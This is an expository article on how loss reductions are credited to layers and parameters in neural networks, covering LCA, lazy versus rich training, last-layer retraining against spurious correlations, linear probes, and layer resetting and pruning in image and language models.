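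The example also shows that the split depends on how the network is parameterised. The two starting points differ only by the rescaling described earlier for ReLU networks, with c = 2. LCA would give the same credit at both scales if the networks took equivalent steps, but gradient descent doesn't produce equivalent steps. To match the first network's step, the second network's w would have to move by 0.4 and its a by 0.05, but gradient descent moves them by 0.1 and 0.2. LCA therefore describes each run correctly, but it doesn't show that the task required learning in one particular layer, because an arbitrary change in starting scale reverses which layer gets more credit.

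The split also depends on what counts as a parameter. The first network's step could instead be described by two other numbers, w + a and w − a, and the fall would then split into 0.82 and 0.08 instead of 0.71 and 0.19. Redefining the parameters within a layer doesn't change the layer's total, but it does change how much credit a single weight gets. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use this freedom in POLCA, a variant of LCA that splits the loss along chosen directions and by individual example.

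### Nearly half the parameters move the wrong way

In all the networks Lan and colleagues tested, slightly more than half of the parameters helped at a typical step. The share ranged from 50.2% to 57.8%, excluding parameters with an LCA of exactly zero. It was a little higher at the beginning of training, but it stayed close to half even while ResNet's loss was falling steeply. ResNet's share was still between 50.3% and 51.6% when its learning rate, momentum or batch size changed within the range where the network trained well.

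In the ResNet run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the parameters that helped lower the loss most often did so at 53% of steps, and those that helped least often did so at 48%. The parameters therefore did not split into one group that consistently helped and another that consistently hurt.

Oscillation seems to be a large part of the explanation. In ResNet, the average weight reversed direction about every seven steps, and its gradient changed sign about every ten. Lan and colleagues plotted single weights swinging back and forth across a valley. A weight helps on the way down, then hurts when momentum (the fading contribution of earlier gradients to each update) carries it past the bottom and up the other side. Mini-batch noise also plays some part, since using batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, raised the share of helping parameters to 56.2%, though that network did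 significantly worse on test images.

The percentages count signs and ignore sizes, so training can be working well even at "50.7% helping". LCA values have a heavy-tailed distribution, with some very large values in both directions. The average value in the ResNet run was only −2.4 × 10⁻⁹, but it adds up over 273,066 parameters and 5,000 steps. The fall in loss is the net result of much larger increases and decreases that mostly cancel.

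### Layers that raise the loss

Summing over a layer should cancel most of the noise in individual parameters and leave a negative total. This happened in the two main digit networks, where the differences between layers mostly reflected how many parameters each one had. In ResNet with SGD, the first and last layers had positive totals, meaning that their movements raised the training loss over the whole run, while all the other layers lowered it. Lan and colleagues repeated the run ten times, and both positive totals were statistically significant.

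They then froze a layer at its random starting values to test whether training would go better without those movements. Freezing the last layer lowered both the final training loss and the test loss. The neighbouring layers reduced the training loss by less than before, but this shortfall was smaller than the increase the last layer had caused. Reducing the last layer's learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect.

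Freezing the first layer brought no such gain, because the other layers, especially the next two, then reduced the loss by less, which offset about all of the harm avoided. In a typical run the first layer helped for a few hundred steps and then did increasing harm, so Lan and colleagues also tried freezing it when it had helped most, but this didn't change the final loss either. The first layer's movements apparently helped the layers after it to learn, but LCA counts that benefit as part of the other layers' contributions.

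The last layer of AllCNN, another image network, also raised the loss during ordinary training with SGD, but freezing it made the final loss worse. So a positive total can suggest a layer to try freezing, but only retraining the network will show whether freezing helps. Not every network has a layer that raises the loss. When Lan and colleagues trained AllCNN with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately, every layer helped lower it.

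Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer can increase the loss over a whole run because it lags slightly behind the other layers. While the last layer climbs one side of its valley, the other layers change the valley's shape. If they flatten the slope before the last layer turns back, its descent removes less loss than its climb added. Mini-batch noise is not enough to explain the increase, because a mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. Oscillation alone should not favour the wrong direction either.

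They tested this by changing the last layer's momentum. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the gradients that make up an update are on average 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 steps old. They kept this delay for the other layers and trained the last layer with delays from 9 steps down to none. As its delay shrank, the last layer went from raising the loss to strongly lowering it, and its total changed almost in proportion to the delay. The neighbouring layers began to raise the loss instead.

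Cutting momentum from 0.9 to zero normally also makes a layer move about a tenth as far in response to a given gradient. This smaller movement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a tenfold lower learning rate reduces movement by the same amount and only brought the last layer's total close to that of a frozen layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relative delay affects which layers get credit, but it does not explain why the last layer lags when all layers have the same momentum.

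### Layers that learn at the same moment

Layers can contribute different amounts to the fall in loss and still make their largest contributions at the same steps. Lan and colleagues identified the 20 largest peaks for each layer, where a peak is a step at which the layer lowered the loss more than it did at the steps just before and after. In the three-layer digit network, 12 of the 20 peaks fell on the same step in all three layers.

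They repeated this with a separate loss for each digit and found an average of 9.4 such coincidences. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps, the average dropped to 0.4. In the first 400 steps of ResNet's training, at least half of the layers peaked together at an average of 5.8 steps per class.

Large weight movements alone cannot explain this synchrony, because the peaks differed between digits, and a movement is the same whichever digit's loss is being measured. Some synchrony is expected, though, since backpropagation starts from the same output errors for every layer. A large error on sevens therefore tends to increase the gradients of the loss on sevens throughout the network. Because the state of the whole network partly determines which training steps matter for a layer, there is reason for caution about treating the loss change attributed to that layer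 as its independent contribution.

### From image networks to language models

The full method is slow because it needs gradients over the whole training set at every step. For ResNet, computing these took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for 5,000 steps. Storing the values took 6 gigabytes. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, even one full gradient would require a pass through all the data.

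Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the full gradient with the gradient on a freshly drawn mini-batch and averaged the results over 15 updates. Training then took only twice as long as usual. On a sample of 10,000 sentences, which was small enough to compute full gradients, the two versions ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.905). This supports the sampling, but both versions use the first-order formula, so comparing them does not test the error from curvature.

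Zhu and colleagues' translation model had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The last layer of each contributed more than most others, and the encoder's first layer also contributed a lot. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, contributed little. This is partly because Zhu and colleagues divided each group's total by its number of parameters, which tends to give a low score to a large table of embeddings, most of them unused in any given batch.

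Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, applied LCA to 12-layer transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models. They trained models to translate, to predict the next word or to fill in masked words. In all three cases, the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately, received about ten times as much credit as the attention blocks. Part of the difference arises because standard feed-forward matrices have four times as many parameters as the attention matrices. The pattern of credit changed with the training task but hardly at all with the language or the amount of data.

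No complete layer raised the loss over the whole run, whereas Lan and colleagues had found layers that did in image networks. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the task, the architecture or the size of the networks may explain the difference. Their numbers are hard to read as literal changes in loss. The largest rise they report for one component is 95, but a model that gave equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have an average loss of only about 10.4. The values must be on a different scale or contain large approximation errors, so the relative shares are more informative than the sizes.

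*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent application of this kind of accounting, to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its method divides a change in loss among parameters in much the same way as LCA, but uses 100 points along each step, where Simpson's rule uses three. The method also divides a model's behaviour among training examples.

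Because they did not have a record of every step, they simulated one update at each of 37 saved checkpoints, using 3,072 sequences of text in 35 languages, and divided the resulting change in loss on a separate batch. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one Nvidia H100 processor. The average change was −0.000605, and the sum of the shares differed from the measured change by less than 0.0000001 on average.

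Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came from the feed-forward blocks, especially those near the output. After that, more of it came from the attention blocks and from layers further from the output. The embeddings again contributed little. These results fit the earlier one for smaller transformers, because totals over a whole run mostly reflect its early steps, when the loss falls fastest. But the 37 simulated updates together lowered the loss by only about 0.02. Each was measured precisely, but the account of what happened between them is interpolated.

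The same accounting works for any loss, not just the one being minimized. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, which appeared a few months before the LCA paper, used a path integral to find which parameters made a network forget an earlier task while it learned a new one. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) applies this approach to language models fine-tuned with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The paper tracks the loss on old material and keeps a separate term for curvature, which first-order accounts leave out. The trained parameters are factors of a matrix product, like w and a, so a split between the factors would also depend on their starting scales.

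### Credit and necessity

LCA describes the run that took place, so a layer's large share of the credit does not show that the layer had to change for the network to learn. In the first run of the two-weight network, w received 79% of the credit for the first step. If w had been frozen at 1, a could still have risen to 4 and brought the loss to zero. Setting either weight to zero after training would give a prediction of 0 and a loss of 8, regardless of which weight had received more credit. Freezing a layer, deleting it and resetting it to its starting values are different interventions, and their effects need not match the layer's share of the credit.

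Eichin and colleagues also say that their framework is not designed to give causal explanations, but their scores carry some information about which parameters a network needs. In a small image network, they kept the highest-scoring parameters and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed and no retraining, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains after each round of removal.

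## What the hidden layers and the output layer each contribute

The last layer of a typical network only adds up weighted activations. Leaving out the bias, the whole network is

f(x) = W · h(x)

where h(x) is the list of activations that enter the last layer on input x, and W is the output layer's weights. The earlier layers together compute h(x), and its entries are the network's features. Training can lower the loss by changing W, which reweights the features the network already has, or by changing the earlier layers, which produces different features. The loss depends only on the product of the two, so it can fall by the same amount either way.

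Researchers call training lazy if it leaves the hidden features almost unchanged, and rich if it reshapes them. In the simplest lazy case, the hidden layers stay frozen at their random starting values while W learns, which amounts to ordinary regression on random features. But lazy training does not require frozen layers. All the parameters may move, as long as each moves so little that the slopes of the output hardly change. The output then stays close to

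f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting parameters and ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. For a given input those slopes are fixed numbers, so the network learns as a linear model would, with the slopes as its features. A network with millions of parameters can change its output a great deal in this way, because the tiny movements add up.

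### What makes training lazy or rich

Multiplying a network's output by a constant can switch the network from one kind of training to the other. Suppose a network has one hidden weight w and one output weight a, both starting at 1, and its output is α × a × w. Training has to raise the output by 1. With α = 30, the product aw needs to rise from 1 to about 1.033, so each weight grows by about 1.7%. With α = 0.1, the product has to rise from 1 to 11, so each weight more than triples.

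The same thing happens in a larger network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) repeats an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), who coined the term "lazy". A "student" network with 200 hidden ReLU nodes learned to copy a "teacher" network with three. With α = 0.1, the student's hidden weights grew and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, though the loss still dropped.

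Width has a similar effect. Programmers usually draw starting weights with a size proportional to 1/√width, and a very wide network that starts this way trains lazily. If the size of the last layer's starting weights is proportional to 1/width instead, the other weights have to move further to compensate, and the features change.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the balance between layers matters too. In the two-weight network used earlier to explain LCA, for example, the hidden weight changed much more from one starting point than from the other. Lazy and rich are therefore the ends of a range, and the paper finds that on some tasks a network between the two generalises best.

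### Comparing activations before and after the last layer

A network's features can change a lot during training without the network learning anything, so the size of that change is not a reliable measure of richness. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not depend on the starting point and instead compares the activations on either side of the last layer.

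They run a batch of inputs through the network and record the features h(x) and the outputs f(x) for each one. For every pair of inputs, they multiply the two lists of features entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a table A of how similar the inputs look just before the last layer. They make a second table B from the outputs in the same way. After centring both tables, to remove whatever all the inputs have in common, they compute

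D = 1 − Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√Σ Aᵢⱼ² × √Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

The fraction, called centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. D ranges from 0 (as rich as possible) to 1 (as lazy as possible).

The reasoning behind this comes from studies of simpler networks, in which rich training concentrates on as few feature directions as the task needs, or about ten for a classifier with ten classes. The earlier layers have then already sorted the inputs, and no further sorting is needed in the last layer, so the two tables match. In a lazy network, the features also vary in many other directions, and the last layer must still select the useful combination.

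Suppose, for example, that the correct answers for four inputs are +1, +1, −1 and −1. One network has a single feature with those values. Another has that feature and two more, with values (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), but its last layer gives the two extra features zero weight. Both networks have a loss of zero, but D is 0 for the first and 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.42 for the second.

Nam and colleagues tested the measure, D, on a network that could not learn. They trained it on handwritten digits with a strong penalty on large weights and a learning rate near zero, so the weights shrank towards zero and accuracy stayed at 10%. Three older measures (similarity to the starting features, total size of the weights, and how tightly the classes cluster) all changed in the direction that researchers usually interpret as rich learning. D rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating no rich learning. When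 Nam and colleagues rescaled the targets to make training lazier, D rose from 0.05 to 0.11 and then 0.56, while the older measures did not follow the change.

The measure D can distinguish between networks that have the same training accuracy. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 had 100% training accuracy at both step 200 and step 3,000. Between those steps, its test accuracy rose from 5.2% to 99.8%, D fell from 0.51 to 0.11, and its features changed. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking".

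However, D does not show whether the features are good. An image network trained on completely shuffled labels had a D of 0.034, almost the same as the 0.031 of a network trained on the true labels. It had learned a compact set of features for meaningless labels, and it scored 9.5% on test images. D also covers only the last layer, and Nam and colleagues define it for tasks with balanced classes.

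### When it is better to leave the features alone

Nam and colleagues also built a task on which rich training fails. They used the first ten pixels of each MNIST image to encode a label, which was the correct digit in the training images and a random digit in the test images. They then trained a four-layer network in two ways.

| What they trained | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
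| All layers | 100% | 10.0% | 0.0087 |
| Only the last layer | 98.7% | 74.4% | 0.63 |

The fully trained network had learned to rely on the code and ignore the picture, so it did no better than guessing on test images, where the code was useless. In the other network, the random hidden layers mixed the code with the rest of the image and could not learn to isolate it. The last layer therefore had to use the whole image, and most of what it learned still worked on the test images. The fully trained network's test accuracy was 64 points lower, even though its training accuracy was higher.

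A perfect code in the corner of every image is an extreme case. On ordinary MNIST, a convolutional network scored 99.1% with all layers trained and 96.8% with only the last layer trained.

On other tasks the hidden layers have to change. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained networks to decide whether two lists of numbers, z and z′, are the same, then tested them on lists that were not in the training data. They first show by hand that four hidden ReLU nodes can do it. Two of the nodes together compute the size of the sum of all the numbers in z and z′, and the other two compute the size of the difference between the two lists' sums. The output is

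f = |Σz + Σz′| − ρ |Σz − Σz′|

For identical lists, the second term is zero and the output is positive. For different random lists, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% for ρ = 10.

Tong and Pehlevan found that rich training produces hidden weights with this structure. Rich networks generalised after training on far fewer distinct lists than lazy ones, and longer lists made no difference to them. A lazy network keeps its random features, and the number of training lists it needs can grow with the square of their length. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) similarly reports that, on a simple logical task, only rich networks gave correct answers in a part of the input range held out of training.

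Rich training seems to build whatever small set of features best fits the training data. In the equality task those features represent sameness, which also works on new lists, but in the coded digits they represent a shortcut. Reshaping the features has another drawback when a network learns tasks one after another. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks that changed their features more forgot more of their earlier tasks.

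In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that "rich" covers too many different kinds of change. They instead measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, by finding the fewest random dimensions of the activations that keep the classes apart. This measure tracked the degree of richness they had set, and the geometry behind it revealed distinct stages within a single training run.

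### Birds on the wrong background

The coded digits leave open whether a network that relies on a shortcut has failed to learn the real features, or has learned them but given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of places, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in two groups of training images, which contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and doesn't match in two smaller groups, which contain 184 and 56. A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in the two smaller groups.

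Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, reveals this failure. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on several versions of the data, varying the share of images whose background matched the bird. They tested each model on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
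|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model trained on 95% matching images recognised birds on grey almost as well as a model trained only on such images, so it had learned to recognise the birds. Even the model that never trained on a mismatched image scored 94.0%.

The correlation may not explain the whole drop to 73.8%. The model in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn to associate water with waterbirds, yet it scored just 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy about as much as a misleading correlation.

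Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a model's score for a class on a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network thus processed the bird and the background almost separately and combined them at the end, so a strong score for the background could outweigh a correct one for the bird.

If the fault is in how the last layer weighs the features, a new last layer should repair it. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded W, kept the hidden layers fixed, and fitted a new W by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They did this on ten different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also tried it on three other datasets: CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men; MultiNLI, where words such as "never" are correlated with contradictions;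 and CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with toxic comments. The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
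| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Mean accuracy fell on all four datasets with the new last layers, so anyone who judged the models by it would have kept the old ones, including the one that correctly classified fewer than half of the people in CelebA's worst group.

The balanced set was too small to train much more than a new last layer. It had enough images to reweight existing features but not to learn new ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer on it from scratch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%.

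### Where the bird features came from

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about training on biased data than it first appears, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network whose hidden layers had never been trained on Waterbirds. This network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the hidden layers on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised the accuracy only to 92.9%.

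A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining, had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%. Training a new last layer raised it to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, probably too few to learn good features from scratch.

CelebA provides better evidence that biased data can teach the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new last layer took a network trained on CelebA from random weights from 39.8% to 85.0%. An ImageNet network whose hidden layers had not trained on CelebA reached 73.1%. Hidden layers trained only on CelebA's unbalanced photographs were therefore better for classifying hair colour than the general-purpose ones.

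Izmailov and colleagues used the same procedure to test which part of a network special training methods improve. On Waterbirds, Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for standard training. With new last layers, Group DRO scored 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across all the datasets they tested, no special method kept an advantage of more than one or two points once the last layers were replaced. The special methods had mostly learned a better W, since standard training had produced features that were about as good.

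With several of these methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, so engineers had to stop early to get a good model. Izmailov and colleagues also found that training a new last layer made late checkpoints about as good as early ones from the same run. The later training had apparently made the model rely more on the shortcut without erasing the other features.

Later work has tried to explain why retraining helps, especially since it sometimes did so when the held-out set seemed as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first considered an explanation based on the features, but its experiments did not support it. Late in training, the features of all the training examples in a class can shrink towards a single point, which the large groups would dominate. The features of new examples would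 not have shrunk in this way and might give a fairer picture. On four standard datasets, however, this shrinkage did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

The improvement depended on the balance of the held-out data. When its groups had the same proportions as in the training data, a new last layer was no better than the old one. Automatic feature reweighting, which appears to work without group labels, balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out example in a class in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the old model gave to the correct answer and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Most of the examples the old model got wrong come from the small groups, so these groups gain influence. The repair therefore needs information from group labels or from the losses on single examples,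 which the average loss on the original data does not supply.

### Features that the last layer cannot recover

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of the method on Dominoes, which are images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, which are harder to tell apart. The correct answer depends on the bottom half, but in the training data the top half predicts it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. These networks started from random weights, so their features could not have come from earlier training.

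When the two halves agree in 100% of training images, the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. The networks relied entirely on the easy digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a new last layer trained on balanced images recovered the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed 7s and 9s or clothes, though not when it showed cars and trucks. At 95% and 99% agreement, recovery worked for all three.

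Of the two successes at 100%, the one on clothes is doubtful. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a last layer to recognise the bottom half. These networks could not have learned anything specific about the bottom images, but they scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The networks trained on whole images did about equally well on clothes, so general features for reading a 0 or a 1 can account for that result. They did clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, with 99% against 92%. When a shortcut is perfect, good accuracy after retraining the last layer does not by itself show that the original training taught the network the harder feature.

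### Information that is present but unused

Fitting a new last layer to frozen features is an example of linear probing, which Liu and colleagues used to compare language models of equal loss. Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to intermediate layers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A researcher freezes the network, records a layer's activations on many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property of the inputs from them, such as whether a sentence is true. If the classifier predicts accurately on new inputs, a linear formula can predict the property from that layer's activations.

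However, a successful probe may have learned the property with little help from the network. A layer with 4,096 activations gives the probe 4,096 weights, enough to fit any labels on 4,096 examples whose activations are linearly independent. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which they give every distinct word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. If it does nearly as well on these labels as on real grammatical categories, its success on grammar is weak evidence about the network. Networks trained only on the top digits served a similar purpose in the Dominoes experiment.

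Another safeguard is to use a probe that needs no training. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the "logit lens", which applies a language model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers. The result often resembles a prediction of the next token.

Control tasks do not answer the separate objection that a network may contain information it does not use. Suppose two features, h₁ and h₂, both carry a person's year of birth, but the network's output depends only on h₁. A probe that puts all its weight on h₂ can predict the year perfectly, but changing h₂ would not affect the network's output. This happened in the Dominoes networks with 7s and 9s, where a new last layer could predict the bottom digit from the networks' features with 99% accuracy, although the networks' own outputs followed the top digit.

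Information that the last layer doesn't use is still valuable to someone who plans to replace that layer, but it makes the network's present behaviour harder to explain. For example, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a probe may predict later events in a story from a language model's activations even if the model isn't planning them, because the same information can help with the current word.

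Researchers usually test whether activations affect a network's output by changing them and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their features.

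Removing the features that appeared in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's reading. So the probe used some of the same features as the model, but its weights alone could not show which ones.

How researchers train the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's year of birth in Llama-2-7B, using prompts that the model must complete with the year. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that changes the model's answer, so if a probe's direction fails to change it, the probe is at fault. The paper finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that do not steer the model. A probe can also learn a shortcut from its training data, as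 the Waterbirds networks did. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reduces this problem by first transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

A probe can also fail on activations that do affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, on an object-counting task. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of patches that contained objects changed the model's count, though probes could barely read the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same patches, but replacing their activations had little effect. By then the network had apparently gathered the count in a separate summary position, which it uses to make its prediction.

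## Resetting or removing layers to see which ones matter

LCA can attribute much of a fall in loss to a layer, and a linear probe can find information in that layer, even if the trained network would work just as well without what the layer learned. Researchers test whether a network depends on a layer by resetting or removing the layer and running the network again.

### Three ways to damage a layer

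Re-initialisation resets one layer's weights to the random values they had before training and leaves the other layers unchanged. This requires a checkpoint from before the first training step. If the network still works, it does not depend on the changes training made to that layer.

Re-randomisation replaces the layer's weights with new random ones drawn from the distribution used at initialisation. This is a harsher test than restoring the layer's initial weights, because the other layers were trained alongside those weights and may depend on them.

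Removing a layer means passing its input straight to the next layer. This tests whether the network needs the layer's calculation at all.

The two-weight network used earlier to explain LCA can also illustrate resets. It predicts aw, the correct answer is 4, and training starts from w = 1 and a = 2. With very small steps, gradient descent reaches w ≈ 1.66 and a ≈ 2.40, where the loss is zero. Resetting w to 1 raises the loss to 1.28, and resetting a to 2 raises it to 0.22. The increase is almost six times as large for w, although LCA would give w only three times as much credit as a. Resetting both weights brings back the starting loss of 2, which is more than the two single resets add up to. Re-randomising w could raise the loss far more, for example to 20.5 if the new value were −1.

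### Critical layers in image networks

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced both kinds of reset. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the network's performance, and ambient if resetting it makes little difference. They set no exact threshold because the contrast between the two was usually sharp.

Their first network classified handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 256 ReLU nodes. Re-randomising any layer reduced its accuracy to chance. Re-initialising the first layer also did severe damage, but the network still performed well after any one of the later layers was re-initialised. It therefore relied on the particular random weights those later layers had started with, but not on the changes training had made to any one of them.

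Zhang and colleagues measured the typical and the largest change in each layer's weights during training, and neither clearly matched the effect of resetting the layer, so the size of the change does not clearly explain why the first layer was critical. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the same test to agents that learn by trial and error, describes the mismatch in image networks more strongly: later layers often changed a lot, yet resetting them did little harm.

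Whether a layer is critical also depends on the network's size and the task's difficulty. In narrow networks trained to recognize digits, every layer mattered, but as the networks got wider, resetting the later layers did less harm. Widening made less difference on CIFAR10, which is a harder task.

In ResNets, critical layers are spread through the network instead of concentrated at the bottom. A ResNet consists of several stages, each made of blocks. In every block except the first of each stage, a skip connection carries the block's input past it unchanged, and the network adds the block's output to that input. For many of these later blocks, even re-randomisation did little damage to the network's performance, probably because the skip connection carries most of the signal.

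The table gives test error in per cent. For the reset column, Zhang and colleagues re-initialised one of these later blocks at a time, without retraining, and averaged the results. For the last two columns, they trained new networks in which all these blocks either stayed frozen at their random starting values or were absent.

| Data and network | Normal | One block reset | Blocks frozen throughout training | Blocks absent |
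|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting one block of ResNet-152 on CIFAR10 raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but some blocks can matter much more than an average suggests. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 5.36 points, larger than the average increase of 3.8. These figures measure error rather than loss, so a reset could make the network less confident about many images without changing the error.

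### Layers that cover for each other

When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient blocks of ResNet-152 together, the network no longer performed well. Resetting alternate blocks preserved performance much better, and by choosing carefully, they could reset about half the layers at once. A digit-classification network with five hidden layers behaved the same way.

When layers do overlapping work, a network can manage without any one of them but not without all of them. Suppose two blocks each add 1 to the score of the correct class, and the best wrong class scores 0.5. The network still answers correctly if either block stops contributing, but not if both do. Testing one block at a time would give each an importance of zero.

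The networks with frozen blocks show that compensation can also happen during training. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-152 trained with these blocks frozen had an error of 9.17%, close to the 8.54% of the normally trained network. The task hardly required those blocks to learn, but once they had, the rest of the network depended on some of what they had learned. A reset therefore tests what the finished network relies on, which can include things it didn't have to learn.

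Freezing the blocks hurt performance more on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the frozen blocks still helped there by mixing the data at random, since leaving them out was worse. This fits the results for ResNet-152 but not for ResNet-50, which performed better without the blocks than with frozen ones.

Resets can also test whether particular layers store memorised examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset single layers to earlier checkpoints and measured training accuracy separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Much the same layers mattered for both groups, and their depth varied with the architecture. The paper concludes that memorisation is spread across layers.

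### Removing layers from language models

Language models make removal easy because their layers also have skip connections. If x_ℓ is the list of numbers that enters layer ℓ for a token, the layer computes an update f_ℓ and adds it:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

Removing the layer leaves x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ. If the update was small, the next layer receives nearly the same input as before.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the loss. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without further training.

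Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed many layers at once in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the activations entering the block with those leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) )

This is the angle between the two lists, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They removed the block with the smallest angle, usually deep in the network, and then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary text.

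The Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until 45% to 55% of their layers were removed. Their accuracy then fell suddenly to the level of random guessing. The same drop occurred at about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Removing layers, or layer pruning, therefore looks like a way to shrink a model with little loss of accuracy.

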